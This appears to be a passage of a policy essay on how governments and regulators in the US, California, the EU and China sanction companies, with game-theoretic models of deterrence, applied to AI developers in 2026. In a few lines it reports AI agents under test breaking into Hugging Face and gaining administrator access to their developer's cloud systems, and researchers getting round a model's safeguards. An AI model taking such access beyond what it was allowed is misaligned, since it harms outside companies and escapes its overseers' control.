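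A severe sanction could also come from a state court. The day before the public-interest group sued, Florida's attorney general had asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. Judges seldom grant such drastic requests, but state officials were willing to make one. These officials are not responsible for maintaining the lead over China or supplying the Pentagon's software, just as Benjamin Lawsky, New York's banking regulator, was not responsible for the stability of the world's financial system. Officials from both parties have been willing to act, since the attorneys general of Alabama and Florida are Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat.

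### Why was June so different from July?

Five weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, the Commerce Department suspended two Anthropic models over a weakness in their safeguards. The July incident looks worse in almost every respect except its connection to foreign powers.

| | Anthropic, June | OpenAI, July |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Outside researchers found a way around a model's safeguards | Models under test broke into another company |
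| Known victims | None identified publicly | Hugging Face and users of other services |
| Model involved | On sale to the public | Mainly an unreleased research model |
| Foreign threat cited | Military intelligence services, including China's | None |
| Company's first response | Declined to withdraw the model, according to officials | Paused some work and delayed a release |
| Federal response | Shutdown of both models, for 18 days | Monitoring and requests for information |

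The law explains some of the contrast, because export controls are better suited to a product that foreigners can use than to a test inside a company. But the June directive had covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the Commerce Department could probably have barred OpenAI's foreign staff from the research model in the same way. That would have disrupted the work considerably, and carried less legal risk than the department had taken in June.

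Officials might also have thought that the danger had passed, which would have made a suspension less useful. Hugging Face had already expelled the intruders. But Axios reported that on 19 July, two days before the disclosure, OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud systems. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained to KQED that OpenAI was in effect admitting it did not know how to prevent the same thing from happening again.

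The administration's explanation of its actions in June centers on cooperation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others had tense calls with Amodei before the directive (Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*). A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the weakness had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). OpenAI, by contrast, had agreed in June to let the administration screen the users of its new model (Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). After the break-in, it also helped Hugging Face investigate, and Hugging Face's chief executive praised it for doing so.

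This is the most respectable explanation, because it matches Ayres and Braithwaite's tit-for-tat rule. It fits OpenAI's dealings with the White House better than its dealings with California. The rule also rewards a company for cooperating after an accident, though whether the company ignored warnings beforehand matters at least as much to the public.

Two other differences are unrelated to either company's conduct. First, the June directive had gone badly, and officials who had just retreated from one shutdown would have been slow to order another. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, argued that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while comparable models stayed on the market. Second, after Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins of their own, any rule that suspended OpenAI would have applied to them too, leaving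 customers with few developers to switch to.

Politics may also have influenced the Commerce Department in June. Anthropic had defied the Pentagon in February and was still fighting it in court. No published document shows that this dispute played a role, but the known facts would look much the same if it had.

### China's treatment of Didi

Rivalry between countries does not reliably protect national champions from their own governments, as China's treatment of Didi shows. Didi had driven Uber out of the Chinese market in 2016 and was by far the country's largest ride-hailing company. On 30 June 2021 it sold shares in New York, raising about $4.4 billion, although Chinese regulators had reportedly suggested that it wait. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, opened a security review of Didi and barred it from signing up new users. On 4 July the regulator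 ordered app stores to remove Didi's app.

Didi's position as a champion made it look dangerous. It held detailed records of where hundreds of millions of Chinese people travelled, and it had just put itself under the supervision of American market regulators.

The restrictions lasted about 18 months. In 2022 Didi's shareholders voted to leave the New York exchange, after the company told them it could not complete the review otherwise. By then the shares had fallen more than 80 per cent below their offer price. In July 2022 the regulator fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion or a little over 4 per cent of its 2021 revenue, and fined its two top executives 1 million yuan each. The regulator listed 16 kinds of illegal data collection. It also said Didi had created serious security risks, but kept the details secret on grounds of national security. In January 2023 Didi was allowed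 to register new users again, and its apps returned to the stores.

The regulator had designed the penalty so that the public hardly suffered. People who already had the app could keep using it, and competitors such as Meituan quickly revived their own services for everyone else. The order did little political damage in a one-party state, and Didi had no realistic chance of overturning it in court. So T, P and L were all small, and H looked large to officials worried about American access to Chinese data.

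The state's reasons for relenting are less clear. Didi said that it had cooperated and corrected its faults, which may be the whole explanation. But China's economic growth had fallen to about 3 per cent in 2022, and that December its leaders had promised to support internet companies so that they could create jobs. Economic need may have ended the punishment, though it had not prevented it.

Didi is imperfect evidence about AI developers because China could do without one ride-hailing company more easily than without its best AI laboratory, and Didi's technology mattered little to China's competition with the United States. Still, the case shows that a government can treat a national champion as a security risk and restrict it for a long time. China's restrictions on Didi lasted roughly 30 times as long as the United States' suspension of Anthropic's models.

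The Didi case also shows how a harsh penalty can teach other companies what to avoid. Days after moving against Didi, the regulator opened similar reviews of two other Chinese companies that had just listed in New York, a trucking platform and a recruitment service. In February 2022 a new rule began requiring any internet platform with personal data on more than a million users to pass a security review before listing abroad.

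### Does punishment that follows favour teach compliance?

EFF, a digital-rights group, argued that the Pentagon's sanctions on Anthropic signalled that companies must do what the government wants or be sanctioned too. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called the June directive "baffling", given the administration's willingness to loosen other export controls, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

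The trouble with punishment of this kind is that companies believe in it and still have little reason to obey the rules. What gives a company a reason to comply is the amount by which compliance lowers its risk. Let *p*₁ be the chance of a suspension if the company breaks a safety rule and *p*₀ the chance if it complies. Using *d* for the length of the suspension in days and *c* for its daily cost, as before, the company gains from complying only if

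(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *d* × *c*

is greater than what it would save by breaking the rule.

Suppose again that skipping the required tests would save a company $1 billion and that a suspension would cost it $50 billion. A company on bad terms with the government puts its risk of suspension at 30 per cent if it skips the tests and 29 per cent if it runs them. A company on good terms puts the figures at 1 per cent and zero. Although the first company faces a much higher risk, running the tests is worth only $500 million to each, so both skip them. By contrast, getting onto good terms with the government while still running the tests would cut the first company's risk from 29 per cent to zero, a gain of $14.5 billion.

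Real officials are not quite so indifferent to developers' conduct. After the June directive, Anthropic built a filter that blocked the reported weakness, so fear of the government produced a safety measure. Such fear improves safety as long as officials' requests match what safety requires. Nobody outside the government can check whether they match when the requests are private and the standards unpublished.

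In response to the charge of favouritism, officials point to their June risk assessment and to Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the model. The government also denies running a de facto licensing system, as Kahn and Forlini reported, and in July the White House was reviewing a proposal for an industry standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. New rules for everyone are arguably a better response to a new kind of accident than a penalty for whichever company had it first. That argument would be stronger if the administration had taken the same view in June, when there was less evidence of harm.

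The facts also give the government some support. It had OpenAI limit its June release too, though the two had no quarrel. If the White House had simply wanted to hurt Anthropic, the company's later disclosure of break-ins by its own models offered a better pretext than the one in June, but the White House did not use it. By then, though, Anthropic had made peace with the Commerce Department, so the lenient treatment would also be expected if favour were decisive.

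OpenAI now makes a similar complaint about California. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the company's spokesman said Bonta's suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. Bonta can answer that no other developer is known to have had an accident on this scale. But the first company to face a penalty can nearly always say it was singled out, and an outsider cannot judge the complaint until the regulator has dealt with a second company. Anthropic and Meta have already admitted to break-ins, so California will not have to wait long for a comparable case.

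## Could the European Union punish an American developer it relies on?

Like California's attorney general, the European Commission has no duty to protect America's lead in AI. If it punished OpenAI, most of the lost jobs, savings and prestige would be American. Much of the third-party harm (T) in the condition for punishing, H + D > T + P + L, would therefore fall on people the Commission does not answer to. But European companies and public services that use American models could be harmed too. The American government may also retaliate with tariffs or other measures. A tariff on German cars would add to T, and the carmakers' complaints would add to the political damage, P.

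### The first cases under the AI Act

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, gained its full powers on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. By late August the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Nemko Digital said the Commission asked how the companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, and what they do with outside evaluators' recommendations.

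The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Ayres and Braithwaite would have a regulator begin in much the same way, by asking before insisting.

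Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. So it had not yet formally accused either company of anything.

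A decision could take years. The Commission's latest case against Google began in March 2024, reached preliminary findings a year later and ended with a fine in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). At that pace, a case opened in January 2027 would end in about May 2029. The AI cases may go faster because both companies have admitted the break-ins, but the Commission would probably still be punishing them for tests of models they had replaced long before.

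### Does the Act cover a test inside a laboratory?

The companies' best defence is that the AI Act does not apply to the tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The agents escaped during tests, and the OpenAI model mainly responsible was not on sale. Lawyers have argued that this exemption puts the tests outside the Commission's authority.

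The Commission can point to another part of the Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its sale and use. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among these risks. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

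The strength of the exemption depends largely on what happens to a model after its tests. If a developer tests a model in July and starts selling it in September, the duty to assess risks from development would mean little unless it covered the July tests. The exemption looks much stronger if the developer never sells the model, even if its staff use it every day. According to Tech Policy Press, two OpenAI models powered the agent that broke into Hugging Face. If one of them was already on sale in Europe, the exemption would be a poor defence for that model.

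The Commission also asked whether the break-ins had affected any organisations in the EU. It probably asked because the Act covers systemic risks to the Union, and an attack that affected only American companies would be harder to bring under it. The legal risk (L) of a fine is therefore high. If the Court of Justice ruled for the companies, the Commission would have no power over internal testing until legislators amended the Act.

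### How large are European fines?

The Commission has more experience fining American companies under older laws. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates competition on the largest online platforms, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content and transparency. Like the AI Act, both cap fines at a share of worldwide turnover.

| Fine | Law | Approximate share of a year's revenue | Maximum |
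|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018: €4.34 billion | Competition law | 4.5% | 10% |
| Apple, April 2025: €500 million | DMA | 0.1% | 10% |
| Meta, April 2025: €200 million | DMA | 0.1% | 10% |
| Google, September 2025: €2.95 billion | Competition law | 1% | 10% |
| X, December 2025: €120 million | DSA | Perhaps 5% | 6% |
| Google, July 2026: €890 million in two decisions | DMA | 0.25% | 10% for each decision |

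McNeil's *EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown* (2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in $403 billion in 2025. Security Affairs' *Google Fined €890M Under EU Digital Markets Act* puts the EU's competition fines on Google at €10.38 billion in total over nearly two decades, which is about 11 days of Alphabet's 2025 revenue.

The smallest fine in the table, against Elon Musk's social network X, may have been the largest relative to the company's revenue. X does not publish its accounts, but if its revenue was about $3 billion that year, the fine was nearly 5 per cent of that. The Commission may therefore be more willing to impose a fine near the maximum when the company is small.

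Fear of retaliation may explain why the fines on Google have shrunk since 2018, but there are other explanations. Google's duties under the DMA had applied for only about two years, while its conduct in the 2018 case, over the Android operating system, had gone on for much longer. Google had also begun to change its search pages, and the Commission called some of the changes substantial progress.

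If the Commission fined OpenAI the same share of revenue as it fined Google in July, the fine would be about $125 million, less than a day's revenue at OpenAI's October rate. The maximum under the AI Act would be about $1.5 billion. OpenAI could also appeal. EU courts recently upheld Google's Android fine after almost eight years of review, DW reported.

Google must also obey the orders that came with the July fine, and these may matter more than the money. It had 60 days to change how it ranks its own services and what it lets app developers tell customers, or risk periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of turnover. A week earlier, the European Commission had told Google to open Android to competing AI services and share search data (*Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

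### Has American pressure worked?

The clearest sign of hesitation came in September 2025, when The Hill reported that the Commission had held back a fine on Google while it waited for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars. Reuters attributed the delay to Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, who had questioned the decision. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine within days anyway, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation to get it cancelled, according to UNN's *Trump threatened the EU with a trade investigation over Google fine*.

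After the December 2025 fine on X, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, complained that the EU had promised fair treatment of American technology companies in that summer's trade deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). Within two weeks of the fine, his office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists DHL, SAP and the French AI developer Mistral among the companies the office named. On December 23, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act, and the others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Unlike a tariff, the prospect of a visa ban gives officials a personal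 reason to be lenient.

The Commission still fined Google in July 2026, on the day the White House announced new tariffs on US trading partners, including the EU. The next day, Trump said that the EU would "pay a very big price" and that he was opening a trade investigation (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*). Greer said talks could happen only "during a ceasefire" (USTR, 2026, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*).

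These threats also have a credibility problem. TrendForce (2026) noted that Greer's office had not formally opened the investigation four days after the fine. A new one would take months, and Trump has carried out some of his tariff threats but backed away from others, according to Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*. A European commissioner therefore has to guess how likely a tariff is and how long it would last, much as a developer has to guess about a suspension.

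The Commission has delayed at least one fine, but Trump's threats did not stop it from imposing that fine or later ones. American pressure may have had more influence on rules that had not yet taken effect. Semafor's *US ‘disappointed’ with EU over Big Tech treatment* (2025) reported that European officials said they were merely applying existing rules and had begun to delay or ease upcoming ones.

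Giving in to Washington also has political drawbacks in Europe. Many European officials saw Trump's attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 as a turning point, according to *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026). An official who drops a case after an American threat now risks looking weak at home, which reduces the political advantage of sparing a company over punishing it.

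American officials might find it harder to call a fine over the break-ins discriminatory, since California is suing OpenAI over the same events. The administration might also be less eager to defend Anthropic than Google, because it has been in dispute with Anthropic for much of the year. But it cares more about leading in AI than about how Google ranks hotels. It would probably react much more strongly to a ban than to a fine.

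### A fine or a ban?

The AI Act gives the Commission two main sanctions, fining a developer or restricting its products on the European market, and a restriction would harm European users far more. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it in Europe. The maximum fine of 3 per cent would cost it $1.5 billion. For the developer to lose as much in sales, the Commission would have to keep all its products off the European market for about 55 days. During that time European customers would go without services they had been willing to pay $1.5 billion for. If the developer paid the fine instead, the customers would keep their services and the money would go to the EU.

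A restriction is therefore a wasteful way to punish, and it makes sense only if it removes a danger. Whether it does depends on where the danger is. The summer's break-ins happened in tests inside American laboratories, and taking ChatGPT away from Europeans would not make those tests safer. A restriction would be much more useful against a model that helped its users attack European hospitals.

European officials have also already experienced a loss of access, because the June export-control directive cut off European users of Anthropic's two newest models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, protested that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). In July, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, she said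 that models with strong cyber abilities must be safe and that Europeans must have access to them. A company could reasonably doubt that she would cut off that access herself a few months later.

The EU's institutions also rely on the developers for their own work. Anthropic has offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, and only about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the office gained enforcement powers, according to Pisonero Hernández.

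The Commission could reduce the harm by restricting only a new model, ideally before its release, when no customer depends on it yet. This would be easier to apply than the June directive, since a company can block a country more easily than it can check its users' nationality. The Commission could also ask the developer to fix its test environment, and impose the restriction only if the developer refused. In the case of the break-ins, this would address the danger directly and barely affect European users.

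A developer might respond by threatening to leave Europe. This is more plausible than a threat to leave the United States, because the company would keep its chips and staff. But a company with many European customers would lose far more in sales than it would pay in fines. It might still hold back a single product from Europe if complying would cost more than the product's sales there.

### Would buying European help?

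European governments have been looking for ways to rely less on American technology. In October 2025 Virkkunen proposed that public bodies prefer European AI when they buy, according to Open Future's *The European Commission presents the "Apply AI" Strategy* (2025). The law firm Steptoe describes a wider "tech sovereignty" package that would extend such preferences to other technology.

Governments have several reasons for planning European substitutes for American models, including jobs and fear of another American shutdown, but the substitutes would also make sanctions easier to use. The US Air Force did something similar when it helped Lockheed become an alternative to Boeing. A European substitute could be worse than the best American model, as long as it kept a hospital or a tax office running for a few weeks while the Commission enforced a restriction.

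Europeans could already replace one American developer with another, which is quicker and cheaper than building their own. Switching works less well if the Commission acts against OpenAI and Anthropic at once, as it may be about to do. It also gives no protection against the American government, which can restrict all American developers together. In a serious dispute, the American government could respond to a European ban by cutting off the replacement models. A European supplier would offer better protection, although it may still depend on American chips.

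Buying European also has drawbacks. Public bodies would sometimes pay for weaker software, and Steptoe warns that the EU could lose productivity and provoke a faster escalation with Washington. Preferences in public purchasing have little effect on private companies, which can keep choosing American models. The United States could also retaliate against European suppliers, since Greer's office had already put Mistral on its list of possible targets in December 2025.

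## What happens to smaller penalties when the largest one is not believed?

The European Commission could probably collect a fine from OpenAI even if nobody believed it would ever take ChatGPT off the European market. But a regulator also wants test records, visits by outside evaluators and repairs to a faulty test environment, and a company can cooperate with these requests promptly, slowly or hardly at all. A company that is sure its regulator will never suspend it may cooperate less.

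### What the top tier does for the tiers below

Ayres and Braithwaite pointed out that many regulators have only one effective power, which is to withdraw or suspend a licence. Using it against a television station would take the station off the air, which politicians and the public would tolerate only after an extraordinary offence. When the regulator asks the station to correct something smaller, the station can see that the implied threat is empty. A very strict law can therefore leave an industry hardly regulated at all. Ayres and Braithwaite compare such a regulator to a country that has nuclear weapons but no conventional army, and so has no suitable response to a small attack.

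They also describe a law that covers five offences of increasing seriousness but offers only two penalties, both too harsh for the two mildest offences and too lenient for the most serious. The FRONTIER Act would leave a similar gap between its ordinary fines and a suspension. The Secretary could not suspend a developer merely for keeping its auditors out, even for six months.

Ayres and Braithwaite also claimed that cutting off the top of the enforcement pyramid would weaken persuasion at its base. A company answers a warning letter partly because a fine may follow, and pays the fine without contesting it partly because a harsher penalty may come next. They drew on a 1985 bargaining model by Langbein and Kerwin, in which a company that would otherwise comply does better by holding out, because delay postpones the expense of complying and the regulator may offer concessions in the meantime.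 Holding out stops being worthwhile only if the penalty grows while the company waits, so a regulator that cannot escalate rewards delay.

The threat is also useful to people inside the company. A nursing home administrator told Braithwaite's research team that without the inspectors "we'd have no power with the proprietor", and corporate safety departments sometimes exaggerate a regulator's power in order to gain more authority. An AI developer's safety team that wanted to delay a release by a month would have a better chance of persuading the board if the directors thought a suspension was possible.

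### The most a company will accept

Suppose a regulator offers a developer a settlement. The developer pays a fine, F, and makes a repair that costs C, and the regulator closes the case. If the developer refuses, the regulator's only remaining weapon is a suspension that would cost the developer S. The developer thinks there is a chance q that the regulator would use it. A company that cares only about money will accept the settlement if

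F + C ≤ q × S

The most a regulator can get by agreement is the cost of a suspension to the company multiplied by the probability the company assigns to it. In an invented example, the repair costs $0.4 billion and a suspension would cost $5 billion. If the company puts the chance of suspension at 50 per cent, the limit is $2.5 billion, so it will accept a fine of up to $2.1 billion on top of the repair. If it puts the chance at 10 per cent, the limit is $0.5 billion and the largest fine it will accept is $0.1 billion. Below 8 per cent, it will refuse to make the repair even with no fine.

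When q falls from 50 to 10 per cent, the ceiling falls by 80 per cent, but the fine falls by 95 per cent because the repair costs the same as before. A regulator that cares most about safety will give up the fine before the repair. The public may then see a settlement without a fine and conclude that the violation was minor, when the regulator dropped the fine because the company doubted the threat. The ceiling also helps explain how HSBC could win softer terms after prosecutors had privately decided not to prosecute.

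The formula uses the company's own estimate of q, which the regulator may misjudge. If the regulator puts q at 50 per cent and the company puts it at 10, the regulator may demand $2 billion from a company that will pay at most $0.1 billion. The talks will then fail, and the regulator will have to impose a suspension it had hoped to avoid or back down in public.

A company may accept more than the formula predicts if it has other reasons to settle. A company about to sell shares, as Anthropic was in June 2026, loses something just by fighting its regulator in public. A company may also repair a fault because its managers think they should.

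### Why a harsher sanction can deter less

If the ceiling is q × S, a legislature might try to raise it by making S as large as possible. Economists once had a formal argument for something like this. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) describes the standard result that, in certain circumstances, the best fine takes everything the offender owns, because the authorities can then save money by catching fewer offenders. That result assumes that the size of a penalty and the chance of receiving it can be chosen separately.

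The choices are not separate if officials consider the harm a penalty does to others. The condition for punishing was H + D > T + P + L, with the benefits of punishment on the left and its costs on the right. Suppose that every dollar the company loses in a suspension costs the public two dollars, so the right-hand side is 2S. The benefit varies from case to case, and the company thinks it is equally likely to be anything from zero to $20 billion. The chance that the benefit exceeds the cost, with S in billions of dollars, is then

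q = 1 − 2S/20 = 1 − S/10

The table shows what happens as the sanction becomes harsher. All the figures are illustrations, and the repair still costs $0.4 billion.

| Company's loss, S | Cost to the public, 2S | Chance of suspension, q | Expected punishment, q × S | Largest fine the company will accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $4 billion | 80% | $1.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| $5 billion | $10 billion | 50% | $2.5 billion | $2.1 billion |
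| $9 billion | $18 billion | 10% | $0.9 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $9.8 billion | $19.6 billion | 2% | $0.2 billion | None, and it refuses the repair |

Expected punishment is greatest when S, the company's loss from suspension, is $5 billion. Beyond that, the chance of suspension falls faster than the loss grows, so a $9 billion sanction deters less than a $2 billion one. If the public lost only one dollar for each dollar the company lost, expected punishment would peak at $5 billion, twice the previous maximum, when S was $10 billion. A company the public depends on heavily is therefore harder to deter, even under the same law.

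The result depends on officials weighing the costs, and some may punish out of duty. If one official in five would suspend the company whatever the cost, the $9 billion sanction would have an expected value of about $2.5 billion, against $3 billion for the $5 billion sanction, so the harsher penalty would still deter slightly less. If half of officials acted from duty, a harsher sanction would always deter more. A developer would have to judge which kind of official it was likely to face, and whether a president who weighed the costs could overrule an official who acted from duty.

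Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, found a similar effect in criminal courts. Where a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, raising the penalty makes conviction less likely, so setting the maximum penalty for every offence may encourage crime. He proposes fines that rise with the seriousness of the offence. Ayres and Braithwaite's examples include police officers who decline to arrest drunk drivers when the law makes prison mandatory.

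Andreoni's mechanism depends on doubt about guilt, so it matters less when a company admits the facts, as HSBC did. The table's mechanism works even when guilt is certain, because the penalty would harm the public just as much whether or not the company is guilty. If a developer contested the facts and was also hard to replace, the two effects would add up.

A harsh maximum penalty need not weaken deterrence if the regulator can choose a milder one. A regulator free to impose any loss up to $9 billion could threaten $5 billion. The problem arises when the law provides only the harsh penalty, or attaches a harsh consequence to a milder one, as the charter rule did by adding possible closure to a bank's conviction. This supports Ayres and Braithwaite's call for many tiers of penalties as well as a severe maximum.

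Braithwaite has since accepted that a harsher top tier can do damage. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (Braithwaite, 2014) repeats the claim that tougher sanctions at the peak lead to more regulation through cooperation at the base, but makes an exception for violence. Research on resistance movements had found that nonviolent campaigns against governments were twice as likely to succeed as armed ones, and that adding a violent wing made a nonviolent campaign less effective. Suspending a licence is not violence, so the exception does not carry over directly, but the theory can no longer assume that a more frightening last resort always helps.

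### Fines that a court can collect

The settlement formula assumed that the regulator had nothing but a suspension to fall back on. Many regulators can also ask a court for a fine, or impose one that the courts will uphold. Once a fine is final, officials can take the money from the company's accounts or from what its customers owe it, so the company's cooperation hardly matters. If G is the fine and r is the chance that the regulator would win it, the condition for settling becomes

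F + C ≤ (q × S) + (r × G)

Suppose a developer faces a maximum fine of $1.5 billion under the AI Act. Even if the developer is certain that the Commission will never restrict its products, so that q is zero, a 60 per cent chance of the fine is an expected loss of $0.9 billion. The developer would therefore still accept a $0.4 billion repair and a fine of up to $0.5 billion.

When developers don't believe a regulator will impose its largest penalty, they also doubt the smaller ones, until they reach one that the regulator can enforce alone. That penalty becomes the effective maximum. In Europe, it is a fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover, while under California's SB 53 it is a fine of only $1 million. A developer that doubts it will ever face suspension still has a reason to settle with the European Commission, but hardly any reason to settle a claim under SB 53.

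Repair orders are harder to enforce than fines. A judge can order a developer to fix its test environment, but the developer's own engineers have to do the work, and they may be the only ones who can tell whether they have done it well. The law can add a daily penalty for refusal, which a court can collect, but the size of that penalty is crucial. If the repair costs $400 million, a company that refuses would take 400 days to lose that much at $1 million a day, and 40 days at $10 million a day.

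Inspections also depend on the company's cooperation. Inspectors with a court order can enter a building, but they need the staff to show them which system to examine and explain what its results mean. An uncooperative company can fully comply with the order and still make the visit useless.

Information is the most important of the tiers that depend on cooperation, because the regulator needs it to impose the fines it can collect. Suppose the regulator has a 60 per cent chance of proving a violation with the company's test records and a 20 per cent chance without them. If the possible fine is $1.5 billion, handing over the records raises the company's expected fine from $0.3 billion to $0.9 billion. A company that cares only about money will hide them unless doing so would cost it more than $0.6 billion.

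The AI Act lets the Commission fine a company up to the same 3 per cent for withholding information. If the Commission could add a second $1.5 billion fine for the missing records, it would need at least a 40 per cent chance of proving that the company had held something back to deter withholding. That is hard when nobody outside the company has seen the records. OpenAI reportedly answered California's subpoena mostly with public information and redacted documents. This is roughly what we would expect from the calculation if a company does not fear the consequences, though OpenAI's lawyers may have had other reasons.

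### The power that nobody uses

The best counterargument is that regulators with drastic powers often get results without using them. Grabosky and Braithwaite (1986), in *Of Manners Gentle*, interviewed senior officials at 96 Australian agencies and sorted the agencies by how they enforced the law. They called one group of 17 the "benign big guns". Its core members included the Reserve Bank, which could take over a bank or seize its gold; the Broadcasting Tribunal, which could revoke a station's licence; and oil and gas inspectors, who could shut down a rig. These agencies hardly ever used these powers. A lawyer for a consumer group described the Tribunal's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows", but Grabosky and Braithwaite argued that no business could ignore an agency with so much power.

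Ayres and Braithwaite later suggested why unused powers might work. A company facing several possible sanctions has to estimate the chance of each, which is difficult and expensive even for a large company with excellent lawyers. This leaves the regulator room to bluff. A regulator that could win political support for a severe sanction only once might still benefit for years if it used the sanction against a powerful company and won.

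The Australian evidence for this is thin. As Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged, the study did not measure how well the 96 agencies achieved their aims, so it cannot show whether the benign big guns did better than the others. The researchers used a computer program to group the agencies by 39 features, including whether an agency had enormous powers that it threatened to use but never used. The program was likely to put such agencies together whatever effect their powers had on companies, so the existence of the group also proves little.

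The 1986 book also gave a less flattering explanation for the gentleness of Australian regulators, finding that many had no real strategy. They appealed to industry to behave responsibly, prosecuted a few cases for show, tried to keep problems from becoming scandals and passed difficult cases to other agencies. A third of the agencies with the power to prosecute had not used it in three years, and enforcement was gentler still when the offender was a big business. Outsiders can have trouble telling an agency that companies respect from one they have learned to ignore.

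Companies can learn how firm a regulator is from its response to a serious violation. Suppose a developer thinks its regulator is equally likely to be firm or reluctant. A firm regulator suspends the offender after 80 per cent of serious violations, and a reluctant one after 10 per cent, so the developer puts its own risk of suspension for a serious violation at 45 per cent. If another developer then commits a serious violation and the regulator suspends it, the estimate rises to about 72 per cent. If the regulator does not, the estimate falls to about 23 per cent, and a second violation without a suspension lowers it to about 13 per cent.

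If a suspension would cost the developer $5 billion and a repair $0.4 billion, the regulator's first failure to suspend after a serious violation would reduce the largest fine the developer would accept from about $1.85 billion to $0.74 billion. Years without a suspension would not have this effect if nobody had committed a serious violation. The "benign big guns", regulators with severe powers they rarely use, may therefore have stayed credible because their industries seldom gave them reason to use those powers.

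In June, the Commerce Department suspended two Anthropic models, which should have raised every AI developer's estimate of the risk of sanctions. In July, the federal government took no comparable step after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A careful lawyer would not read too much into the July case, because OpenAI does not seem to have broken a clear federal safety rule. But companies also listen to what officials say. In 1987, the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal publicly called it "a toothless tiger" because of gaps in its legislation. The Tribunal still had strong powers in other matters, and Ayres and Braithwaite wondered whether stations would stop fearing those too. President Trump's remark that he did not want to restrict AI companies could likewise make developers less afraid of the powers he still has.

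### Reputation with only five developers

A regulator might carry out one expensive suspension to make its later threats believable. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) gives a reason to doubt that this can work. A chain has a shop in each of 20 towns, and in each town one local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If one opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war, which hurts both. Common sense suggests that the chain should fight the first few competitors to frighten off the rest.

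But in the twentieth town the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it will share the market. Everybody knows this, so fighting in the nineteenth town cannot frighten the twentieth competitor, and the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights and all 20 competitors open their shops. Selten did not think real people would behave like this. He called the gap between the logic and plausible behaviour disturbing, and suggested that a theory of how people actually decide would have to allow for limited rationality.

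Milgrom and Roberts (1982) showed that the chain's threat to fight can be credible if it faces an endless series of possible competitors, although the same model allows many other outcomes. They, and Kreps and Wilson in a parallel paper, also showed that a chain can keep a reputation for toughness in a limited series if competitors suspect that it might enjoy fighting. A regulator known to contain a few officials who would punish out of duty may benefit from the same suspicion.

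Each town in Selten's story stands for a decision about whether to defy the chain. A developer makes such a decision with every important release, so the series can be long even though there are only about five leading American developers. Suppose a suspension would cost the public $10 billion and directly prevent $2 billion of harm, so that deterrence has to provide the other $8 billion. If deterring a violation is worth $0.5 billion, the suspension has to deter 16, which would be impossible if the five developers faced only one decision each. If each made four major releases a year, they would face 20 decisions a year between them, and a suspension that prevented a violation in one decision out of five would cover its cost in four years.

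Officials may not be willing to wait for the benefits of a reputation for imposing penalties. The present American administration leaves office in January 2029, so officials who took the blame for a suspension in 2027 would see only part of the benefit. Their last year resembles the last town in Selten's chain-store paradox, where the store has no later competitors to deter. An agency has more reason to build a reputation if its leaders serve long terms and expect to deal with the same companies for a decade.

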